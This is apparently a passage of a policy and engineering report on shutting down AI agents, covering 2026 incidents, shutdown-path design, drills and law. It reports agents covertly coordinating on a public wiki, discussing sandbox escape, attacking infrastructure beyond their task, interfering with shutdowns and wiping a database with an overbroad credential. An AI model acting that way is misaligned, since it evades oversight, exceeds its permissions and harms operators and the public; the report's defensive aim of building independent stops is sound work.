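In a third case, outsiders found the messages. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that four researchers looked for traces of AI agents online after the attack on Hugging Face. They found that agents doing timed web-research tasks had been sharing answers on DSEWiki, a German site for software developers. According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, people had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade. The agents left about 18,000 posts in six weeks. The news article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 author names, but the agents chose these names themselves, so the number of agents is unknown.

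A moderator of the site was the first person known to have noticed the posts, and began removing them as spam on 2 June. The moderator had no reason to suspect what the messages were, and could delete pages but not stop the agents. Two weeks later, the traffic grew to about 13,000 edits in a week. The agents made backup copies when they detected that pages were disappearing.

Activity fell to zero on 22 June. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down, though their runs may have ended on their own. Another burst followed on 1 and 2 July. Reuters, which Willison quotes, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks before the researchers published their findings in September. It also reported that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

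Because this record was public, the researchers could study it without the company's permission, and nobody could limit the dates they examined. But they had only the posts, not the agents' reasoning or instructions, and they acknowledge gaps in what they know about the agents' actions. The link to OpenAI is also partly circumstantial. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. Reuters' sources make the link considerably stronger.

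The list of sites is probably incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found activity on 12 more websites, some of it from before and after the period they first described. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who were still finding more sites.

### From test systems to ordinary deployments

The incidents show that current models can do these things, but not how often agents in ordinary use will. OpenAI and AISI had turned off safeguards that their customers or the public would normally encounter. Some tasks were impossible, or appeared so to the agents, and OpenAI gave some agents enough computing time to work for days. The wiki case suggests that such behavior doesn't require a hacking exercise, since those agents were doing web research with permitted internet access. But they were also in a test, and AISI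 knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

OpenAI ran preliminary experiments to measure how much its normal safeguards would help. A model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level when the model ran with an OpenAI product's harness and instructions. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tested. The company designed these experiments after the incident and has an interest in the result, but the reduction would be substantial even if overstated.

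The reduction from product safeguards might still be too small for a very large group of agents. If safeguards cut each agent's chance of attacking from 50% to 0.5%, at least one of 1,000 independent agents would still almost certainly attack. If the agents shared a message board, one that succeeded could pass its method on to the others. This example shows how the risk grows with scale, but it isn't a forecast, because ordinary work seldom gives 1,000 agents impossible tasks.

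The published cases are also a poor basis for estimating how often such incidents happen. Nobody has published the total number of comparable runs, and the list of incidents may be far from complete. California is suing OpenAI over the attack. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the complaint alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, of which it had made 27 public.

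The failures in OpenAI's response are more directly relevant to ordinary firms than the agents' behaviour is, because they did not depend on missing safeguards in the model. Any company can run a shared service that doesn't keep its users separate, or restart a system after fixing only part of the problem. At the three-agent firm, a technician might notice the agents leaving each other notes in an unexpected place, conclude that the notes had done no harm, and let the job finish. The firm's reporting rules would determine whether anyone with the authority to stop the agents heard about the notes.

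## How an independent shutdown path is built and tested

Suppose the technician does report the notes, and a manager decides to stop all three agents. The manager needs controls that work whether or not the agents cooperate. Factories and chemical plants have relied on such controls for decades, and their safety standards explain how to keep the stop control separate from the system it stops.

### What industrial safety standards require

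A chemical plant's ordinary control system keeps a tank at the right temperature by reading a sensor and adjusting a heater. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the system goes on heating. A safety cut-off that used the same sensor would get the same low reading and leave the heater on. Plants therefore give the cut-off its own sensor, processor and switch.

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to industries such as chemicals and oil refining. Under IEC 61511, designers must keep the safety system independent enough that a fault in the ordinary controls can't disable it. If the two share a component, that component must meet the safety system's stricter requirements. In an agent system, the harness and the orchestrator are the ordinary controls, so a firm that can stop its agents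 only through the harness needs the harness to be as reliable as the shutdown mechanism itself.

ISO 13850 covers emergency stops on machinery, such as the red button beside a conveyor belt. The stop must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. After someone presses the button, the machine must stay off until a person resets it, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. Designers may have the stop cut power immediately or after a controlled halt, whichever is safer. Under the standard, the button supplements guards and other protection and cannot replace them. For AI agents, the closest thing to a guard is a tight limit on what each agent can access, which works even when nobody has noticed a problem.

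The comparison with industry is imperfect because an AI agent, unlike a stuck sensor, may look for a way round the cut-off. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit flaws in the controls. A flaw that would come to light by chance once in ten years might cause trouble on the first day if an agent is searching for it.

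### How one fault can disable two stops

Suppose the firm can stop the mail agent either by revoking its login or by cutting its network connection, and each method fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 uses. But perhaps staff control both methods through one administrator account, and a tenth of the failures happen because nobody can get into that account. Those failures disable both methods at once. The rest, 0.009 for each method, are still independent, so the chance that both fail is

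0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081

or about once in 925 uses. The shared cause produces more than nine-tenths of these double failures, although it is behind only a tenth of each method's failures. Safety engineers call the shared fraction beta, and IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating it.

| Design | How often every method fails |
|---|---|
| Two methods with no shared causes | 1 in 10,000 |
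| Two methods, with 10% of failures shared | 1 in 925 |
| Three methods, with 10% of failures shared by all | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two methods that each fail half as often, with 10% shared | 1 in 1,900 |
| Two methods, with 1% of failures shared | 1 in 5,000 |

A third method barely helps if the same fault disables it too. The firm gains far more by giving the firewall its own administrator account. Other shared causes of failure are easy to overlook, such as a single cloud provider, a single login service, or one engineer who made the same mistake in both configurations. OpenAI's package store was one such cause, a single weak component that undid two forms of isolation.

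### From the order to the confirmed halt

An engineer can check each step of a shutdown path with three questions. Does an agent have to do anything for the step to work? Can an agent change the step? Does the step use a login or machine that the agents also use? The table applies these questions to a careless first design at the three-agent firm, in which every step has a flaw.

| Step | First design | Flaw | Repair |
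|---|---|---|---|
| Order the stop | The stop button is on a web page that runs on the planner's machine | Shared machine | A separate console with its own staff logins |
| Block new work | A message tells the planner to assign no more tasks | An agent must act | The task queue, which no agent controls, refuses new tasks |
| Revoke credentials | The mail agent can issue itself a new login | An agent can change it | Only a service run by staff can issue logins |
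| Cut the network | The agents' administrator account also controls the firewall | Shared login | An account that the agents never use controls the firewall |
| Cut access to the model | The harness, which the planner can edit, stops calling the model | An agent can change it | The model's provider or a separate gateway rejects the agents' keys |
| End the processes and prevent restarts | A script in the shared folder ends them | An agent can change it | Software outside the agents' virtual machines switches the machines off and keeps them off |
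| Cancel queued actions | The mail agent deletes its own queue | An agent must act | The mail server holds or deletes the messages |
| Preserve the records | The only log is on the records agent's machine | Shared machine | Software copies each new entry to separate storage |
| Confirm the halt | The planner reports that all three agents have stopped | An agent must act | Staff check the mail server, the model gateway and the firewall |

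The repairs all move the decision out of the agents' reach, as several companies have also recommended to the US government. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments to NIST, the US standards agency, in which Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum all argued for at least one enforcement layer that sits outside the model and applies fixed rules. FAI and CSET, two policy research organisations, cited attacks that got past models' own defences more than 90% of the time. Some of these companies sell security products, but their recommendation is also consistent with the shutdown experiments, in which models given the task of stopping another agent often interfered with the shutdown.

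The firm needs several steps because each one alone leaves something running. If staff cut only the agents' access to the model, the agents can make no new decisions, but a script an agent started earlier keeps going. Switching off the virtual machines ends the script, but not a job the agent scheduled on another server. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a similar conclusion from a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants. Isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many connected services, so responders also need to trace its permissions.

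Staff should first hold outgoing mail, then block restarts, and only then end any process. If they need to know what an agent was doing, they can pause its virtual machine, which halts the programs and keeps their memory for investigators.

Revoking credentials is harder when agents share them. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) describes an agent that uses the same token as two other automated programs, so nobody can tell which permissions belong to which. Revoking that token also stops the other two programs, which gives staff a reason to hesitate. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends a separate key for each agent. Staff can then disable one key at the provider's end without affecting the other agents.

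Confirming that the agents have stopped can take longer than stopping them. Even if no email leaves the firm for an hour after the stop, an agent may have scheduled a job for Monday. Staff have to check for scheduled work in every system the agents could write to, and keep watching until the last access token has expired.

### Designing the environment so that staff can cut it off

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, following several incidents of unsanctioned activity. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Ending the agent's process may not be enough. The NCSC also calls for controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agents and the infrastructure that runs their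 model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should, where possible, keep the agents, their supporting services and the model in separate environments.

The NCSC grades network restriction on four levels and has a similar scale for compute isolation, meaning how far an agent's computing is separated from other work.

| Control | Lowest level | Highest level |
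|---|---|---|
| Network restriction | Unrestricted access | No external network, with the model hosted locally |
| Compute isolation | The agent runs alongside other work without isolation | The agent runs on dedicated hardware, separate from other work |

Both scales are mainly about preventing harm, but they also affect how hard the agents are to stop. If an agent has unrestricted network access, staff may not know which outside services it has contacted or left work with. If the network allows only a short list of connections, staff know where to look. An agent on dedicated hardware is easier to switch off because nothing else goes down with it, whereas switching off a shared machine might also stop the firm's payroll, which would make staff hesitate.

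The top network level changes the model step in the table. An outside provider can reject an agent's key even if the agent has taken over the firm's own machines. A firm that hosts its model locally loses that option, so it has to run the model on hardware the agents can't control and make sure staff can switch it off.

The NCSC also recommends naming the people responsible for an agent, and suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more staff can intervene. It expects effective practices to change and plans to replace this advice with formal guidance. A firm can also simplify the shutdown path by running fewer agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with US and other agencies, suggests considering lower-risk ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping those of little value.

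### How much agents can do before a stop takes effect

Many services accept a token, which works like a temporary pass, after checking only its signature and expiry time. They don't ask the issuer whether it is still valid. So when staff revoke an agent's right to new tokens, the agent can go on using the one it has. Suppose 40 agents each make 5 calls a minute, with fresh tokens that last an hour. After staff revoke their access, they can still make

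40 × 5 × 60 = 12,000 calls

With five-minute tokens, the limit falls to 1,000 calls. If staff also cut the network after 30 seconds, the agents can make only 100. A proxy can improve on this. The NCSC suggests one that adds the credential to each request as it passes, so the agent never holds the credential and staff can stop all its requests in one place. Every request then depends on the proxy, so the firm needs a second way to stop the agents in case the proxy fails.

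Human delay can let through far more calls than slow-expiring tokens do. The 40 agents in this example would make 66,000 calls in five and a half hours, the time OpenAI took to start ending its runs on 19 July.

Sometimes an agent does damage too quickly for any person to stop it. In *Containing AI agents of chaos*, Vallas describes an incident at PocketOS in which an agent found an overly powerful credential in an unrelated file and wiped the company's customer database and its backups in nine seconds. Vallas works for Goldilock Secure and recommends its approach, in which security software can trigger a rapid disconnection from the network. Disconnection would have helped only if the software had recognised the command as destructive within those nine seconds. Limiting the credential so that it could not delete both the database and the backups would have prevented the loss without any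 need to detect the command.

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* makes the general point that there must be enough time to detect a problem, decide what to do, intervene and confirm that the intervention worked before serious harm occurs. If there isn't, limits on the agent must be in place before it starts work.

### False alarms, and the case for redirecting agents

An automatic stop is faster than a person, but it also stops harmless work when the alarm is false. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs on each side. Suppose a pause of all three agents costs the firm £2,000 in delayed work, and a serious leak costs £200,000. If the pause would prevent the leak, it pays for itself whenever the chance of a leak is above

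2,000 ÷ 200,000 = 1%

By this measure, a pause is justified even if the alarm is right only 8% of the time. If holding the outgoing mail for ten minutes costs £100 and would prevent the same leak, it is worth doing even if the chance of a leak is only 0.05%. The firm can therefore hold mail on weak evidence, pause an agent on stronger evidence, and leave the full shutdown for cases where it can't tell how far the problem has spread.

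The three US agencies go further, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They want shutdown policies to cover monitors that fail or show signs of tampering, as well as harmful activity by agents. This is sensible for the high-risk test systems the practices are mainly about, since harmful activity could go unseen when a monitor isn't working. But it also means that an ordinary software fault can stop the work. Better records reduce this disruption. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that can't see the extent of an AI incident may suspend far more of their systems than necessary.

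The security company Check Point argues that a kill switch should be the last resort, according to the Finnish technology site ETN. It says software should immediately stop agents that an attacker has hijacked, but it thinks a much more common problem is agents that pursue a legitimate task too stubbornly. It proposes steering these agents with software that compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers a safe alternative. In Check Point's own experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as only blocking the action, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without security software. The company also warns that people will find ways around security software that interrupts work too readily.

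Steering works well in the everyday case where an agent picks the wrong tool. But the software has to recognise the dangerous action, and the agent has to accept the alternative. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and carried on. A firm can use steering to make shutdowns rarer, as long as the shutdown doesn't depend on the steering software. Check Point itself agrees that every agent needs a kill switch.

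### Who can press the button

A stop that works on every agent is also a target for attackers, who can use it to halt the firm's business, perhaps for extortion. They could also trigger automatic stops by making harmless activity look suspicious. The agents' users may worry even when the switch is in legitimate hands. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that a US security memo of June 2026 bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed.

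One remedy is to require two people to approve a stop, but this makes the stop less reliable. Suppose each of two managers answers within ten minutes 90% of the time. The chance of reaching both is

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

while the chance of reaching at least one is 99%. An unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a missed one, so either manager should be able to order it alone. The firm can apply the two-person rule to restarting the agents, in line with the principle in ISO 13850 that a restart is a separate, deliberate act. It can also limit what the switch does. If the login for the stop console can halt agents but cannot read their files, change their instructions or delete their records, a thief who steals it gains only the power to interrupt work.

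The person on call also needs to know in advance that they are allowed to use the switch. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alert and a correct explanation of it, but still advised letting the run continue. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should decide to shut down an agent that is part of bought-in software. Contracts and the law largely settle this, but an engineer has to know the answer before building the console.

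### Work that a stop leaves unfinished

Cutting an agent off halfway through a database migration can leave some customers' records in the old format and some in the new. A graceful stop, which gives the agent a few seconds to reach a safe stopping point, avoids much of this damage, provided that software outside the agent enforces the time limit. The agent should lose its network access as soon as the countdown starts, so that it can't send anything out before it stops.

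Engineers can also design the work to survive an interruption. If every email has a unique number and the mail server refuses to send the same number twice, staff can resend the whole queue after a stop without sending customers duplicates. Payments are harder because, as Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out, stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already passed to another system. Staff would have to find out whether the payment was pending, complete or still possible to stop. Help Net Security recommends sorting unfinished work by whether anyone can undo it, which is quick for a draft and slow for a payment in process.

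Some damage appears only later, in systems that nobody knew depended on the agent. In Help Net Security's example, an agent updates a customer record, and a renewals system reads that record every Monday. Weeks after the agent is gone, a customer receives a quote based on old information. Staff can't map such dependencies during an emergency. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking their operations, and what they would lose by doing nothing. Practising essential work without the agents also helps, because a manager who knows that staff can send the delivery notices by hand will be less reluctant to stop the mail agent.

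### Copies on other people's machines

The firm's shutdown path works only on systems the firm controls. If an agent has started a copy of itself on someone else's server, the firm can't switch that server off. It can still revoke every credential the copy might hold and cut off its access to the model, which stops the copy if it relies on the firm's account with a provider. A copy with its own model weights can run without those credentials or that access. The US agencies therefore single out copying weights and running a model without monitoring as two things for operators to restrict.

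Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch for AI is "near impossible to implement today", and compared it to shutting down the internet. He recommends that organisations control their own agents and defend their systems against everyone else's. Agreeing on a wider response could also be slow. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent.

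These limits are a good argument against relying on a shutdown path alone, but they don't weaken the case for having one. An organisation can cut off the machines and accounts that most of its agents run on, and stopping an agent quickly leaves it less time to move anything out of those systems.

### What a firm can buy

CrowdStrike, a US security company, launched AI Kill Switch in late 2026. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports CrowdStrike's claim that security staff can use the product to stop an agent where it runs, keep it from restarting and cut off its access to the corporate network. Nvidia's Sentry, released in September, is meant to monitor and quarantine agents at the hardware level.

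If CrowdStrike's product works as claimed, it covers three important parts of the shutdown path. A buyer would still have to ask about actions already queued in other systems, access to the model, and whether an agent with administrator rights could switch the product off. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, in time, and proving afterwards what it did. The incidents of 2026 support him on knowing in time, since people at OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. But stopping the model was not easy either. OpenAI found another running version of its research model days after staff had reported every copy shut down.

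### Stand-down drills

The surest way to find such a gap is to stop the agents on purpose. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that agents pass a stand-down drill before an organisation gives them access to its systems. In the drill, staff order the agents to stop, then check that the agents have no remaining access and are no longer doing anything. Staff must test the agents as a team, because tests on single agents can miss what they do together. At the three-agent firm, a test of the mail agent alone would not show that the planner starts a replacement when the mail agent stops.

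Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* outlines a drill for broadband companies, which the firm could adapt as follows.

1. Staff give the planner several harmless test jobs, and it divides them among the agents.
2. The jobs include an email that waits in the queue and a calendar change scheduled for the next morning.
3. Halfway through, an authorised employee triggers the stop.
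4. Someone who did not build the shutdown path checks the mail server, the login service and the task queue. They look for queued or delegated work that continued, logins that still work and gaps in the logs.
5. The same person checks the calendar the next morning.

An agent that recognises the drill may behave better than usual. That would spoil a test of its willingness to stop, but it matters less here because the drill tests controls that are supposed to work on any agent. To make the test harder, the firm can replace one agent with a simple program that ignores every request to stop and keeps trying each of its tools. Such a program won't look for clever ways around the controls. The US agencies therefore also recommend having people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them, and using AI systems for this only where a mistake couldn't harm critical systems.

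A few successful drills are weak evidence that a shutdown path is reliable. A path that failed one time in ten would still pass 20 drills in a row about 12% of the time. The firm would need about 300 drills without a failure to support a claim that a method fails less than once in 100 uses, and about 30,000 to show directly that two methods fail together less than once in 10,000 uses. Automatic drills on a test copy of the system could reach 300 but are unlikely to reach 30,000. A better approach is to disable one method on purpose and check whether the other still works, which can reveal a shared cause of failure that ordinary drills would almost never expose.

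Drills also have to continue, because routine software changes can break a stop without anyone noticing. Suppose this happens once a year on average, and only a drill reveals it. Each fault would then last, on average, about half the interval between drills. The stop would be broken about 12% of the time with a drill every three months, and about 1% of the time with a weekly drill. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, similarly suggests that any organisation ask how long it would take to replace every credential, and when staff last actually did it.

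The firm should record the slowest result as well as the average. If 19 drills take 20 seconds each and one takes 40 minutes, the average is under two and a half minutes. But in those 40 minutes, the 40 agents in the earlier example could make 8,000 calls.

The US agencies advise that, after a real incident, operators confirm that the shutdown controls, monitors and network restrictions all work before restarting any agent. They also suggest replaying the incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. For OpenAI in early July, a useful replay would have given the same model access to the rebuilt package store while staff watched for new messages between the agents.

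## Who has the duty and the power to audit and stop agents

Few laws require a firm to build such a shutdown path, rehearse it or let an outsider check it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and finds a binding requirement to stop a system or service in only seven. It also examines more than 1,200 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, to find out whether anyone stopped the system and, if not, what was missing.

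### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit. Of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026, Perez excluded 80 that he had used to develop his coding rules and another 187 in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on each incident and recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been possible. Perez settled their disagreements himself or by rules he had fixed beforehand.

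| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority to carry it out or require it | 506 | 42% |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 | 10% |

Nothing stopped the system in 80% of the incidents. This includes the 52% of incidents that had no usable stop. In the other 28%, more than a third of the unstopped cases, someone could have acted but didn't.

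Perez also defined a stop narrowly, excluding interventions that came after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a Tesla driver died when the car, running on Autopilot, drove under a lorry's trailer. The case counts as unstopped, even though a federal investigation followed. Most stops came from institutions, such as a company withdrawing its product, a regulator or a court. Automatic technical cut-offs accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops.

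The database holds only publicly reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevents harm is seldom reported, so the 80% figure is not the chance that a harmful system will keep running. The coding is also uncertain, because the two models agreed 80% of the time on what had stopped the system but only 60% of the time on whether a stop had been possible. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, and changed the answer in five.

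### Whether the missing part was legal or technical

Of the 632 incidents without a usable stop, the missing element was legal in 506 (80%). Much of this share comes from one coding rule, under which Perez classed harm from AI-generated content on online platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap because the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Excluding them leaves 175 legal cases out of 301, or 58%. This is a rough check, since some of the excluded cases might have counted as legal gaps anyway.

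The pattern reverses for systems that act with little supervision, where the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. But Perez's category is much broader than the agents in this report. The 30 cases involved 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system. The data also ends before the attack on Hugging Face. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted a stop. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco.

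The July attack and the engineering evidence suggest that a legal power to order a stop is of little use if the operator has no working way to carry it out. The evidence from the six software agents is consistent with this, though six is too few to support any firm conclusion about groups of agents. Perez therefore recommends both a power to order a stop and a duty on whoever controls each part of the system to maintain the means of stopping it.

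### When the agents belong to different organisations

Gradient Institute sorts groups of agents into three tiers by how much governance they share. In the first, one organisation runs every agent. In the second, several organisations run agents under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet in an open environment where nobody is in charge. A flight from Sydney to Singapore resembles the middle tier, because two national regulators are involved but a common framework makes the trip routine. The table shows what each tier means for an audit or a shutdown.

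| Tier | Who can see the messages | Who can demand records | Who can stop which agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | That organisation | That organisation | It can stop all of them |
| Several organisations with shared rules | Each sees its own agents' messages, and a shared monitor sees whatever the members agree to provide | Whoever the agreement names | Each stops its own, and the shared platform can cut off any agent that uses it |
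| Open environment | Each sees only its own side | Nobody, unless a law or voluntary standard provides for it | Each stops its own and can refuse contact with the rest |

Suppose the mail agent in the three-agent example belongs to a contractor. The firm can see what its planner sent to the mail agent and what came back. Only the contractor can see the mail agent's full input, its queue and the emails it sent. After a leak, the firm could show that the planner passed on the customer's whole file, but it would need the contractor's records to establish who received it.

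The firm could stop the planner from sending more work and revoke any credentials it had given the contractor. If the emails go out through the firm's own mail server, the firm could block them there. If they go out through the contractor's server, the firm again has to ask for them to be held, but it is asking people with a contractual duty rather than a model.

The contract therefore has to settle matters that the firm could decide alone if it ran all three agents. It could require the contractor to keep every message, hand over copies on request, halt the firm's work within ten minutes, and prove the halt with records from the mail server. It should also require the firm and the contractor to practice stopping the agents together. If the same mail agent serves fifty customers, the contractor will hesitate to switch it off for one of them, so each customer's work needs its own queue and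 credentials.

Gradient Institute suggests that organisations sharing a platform pool their monitoring data and install circuit breakers, which halt activity automatically when a suspicious pattern appears. The pooled data can reveal patterns that no organisation could see alone, such as two firms' agents raising prices in step. It also includes several companies' messages, so the organisations have to agree on who may read it. They also have to agree on who may reset the breakers.

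In an open environment, the firm has much less power to audit or stop agents. If the mail agent starts dealing with an unknown courier's booking agent, the firm can't demand the booking agent's records or stop it. Blocking it may not end the contact, because one agent can use many identities. Gradient Institute describes two possible responses. The firm can tightly restrict its own agents, or let them deal only with agents that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards. The second approach needs registers of identity and reputation that are not yet widely established, so tight restriction is more realistic for now.

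A firm that runs all its own agents usually still depends on other companies. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. In July, the package store through which OpenAI's agents communicated was another such place. Perez found no law that covers a shared channel of that kind.

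### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs and stopping, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

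Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that a person can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a safe state. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think such a system presents a risk, even when used according to its instructions, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028. Even then, the rules would probably not cover the three-agent firm, because sending delivery notices is not a high-risk use.

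If the agents did assess customers for loans, Article 12 would require a log of events, but it does not mention messages between agents. A provider might argue that a list of each agent's tool calls was enough, although that list could omit the message that contained the whole file. If a contractor ran one of the agents, each company would only have to keep the logs under its own control. The Act does not require them to use common identifiers, so an auditor might be unable to match the two sets of logs.

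The rules for the stop button have similar gaps. A recital, which explains the law but does not create duties, mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Article 14 does not require them, so a button that works by sending the agent a message might comply with it. Perez points out that no public authority is allowed to press the button and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

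The authorities can order the operator of a dangerous product to correct, withdraw or recall it, but they may allow up to 15 working days to do so, much longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted. The European Commission can also demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies many different systems. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a model would affect every agent that runs on it, but Perez notes that the Act sets up no emergency procedure for doing so.

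The authorities also need to hear about an incident before they can respond. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, finds that the Act's reporting duty for models is limited and partly unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the law is uncertain.

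### What American law requires, and what Congress is considering

By early October 2026, according to Perez, no American law on AI gave officials the power to halt a running system. The government had nevertheless caused one large shutdown in June, when it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July, after the company trained a filter against the method the government had cited for bypassing safeguards.

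California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to state offices. Such incidents include cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring and seriously increases the risk of catastrophe. Neither law lets an official interrupt the model.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Congress had not passed it by early October.

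According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after a loss of control, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown or hiding its actions from monitors. Unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also justify an order.

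The company would carry out the order itself, and the measures would have to be proportionate. It might have to block certain accounts, reduce the system's computing power, disable one capability or shut down the whole model. It would then have to preserve the model's weights and operational records and confirm that it had complied. Officials could check this through audits and on-site inspections.

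These thresholds could exclude the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack. If the bill requires outside users and revenue for each system, as Anadolu Agency's account suggests, a model used only for a company's own research might not qualify. The three-agent firm would not be covered, though the provider of its model might be.

Vietnam already has a similar power. Under a law in force since March 2026, developers must correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can order a suspension themselves. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no institution exists to coordinate it.

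The table compares the main rules by what an auditor and a responder would need from them. It includes a voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September.

| Rule | Record of messages between agents | Stop independent of the agents | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Event logs, with no mention of such messages | A stop control for a person, with no binding rule on independence | Authorities can request logs, but nobody must confirm a halt |
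| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Operational records, preserved after an order | The developer must be able to cut off the model | Audits and inspections |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act (New York's from 2027) | None, only incident reports | None | State offices receive the reports |
| Vietnam's AI law (in force) | Deployers must record serious incidents | Suspension, by no specified method | Authorities verify incidents |
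| White House accord (voluntary) | None | None | Recommends an outside auditor |

The bill comes closest to requiring an independent stop, since a developer can cut off a model from its own servers without any agent's help. All five rules are weak on records, because a company could follow any of them and still be unable to show how a customer's details got from one agent to another.

### Who checks the company's account

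Many of these rules leave the regulated company to judge whether anything has gone wrong. A deployer in the EU must suspend a system when it has reason to think there is a risk, but it usually can't inspect the model and relies on the provider's instructions. Perez proposes giving deployers access to the provider's test records and requiring the authorities to investigate and give reasons for their decision when a deployer presents credible evidence.

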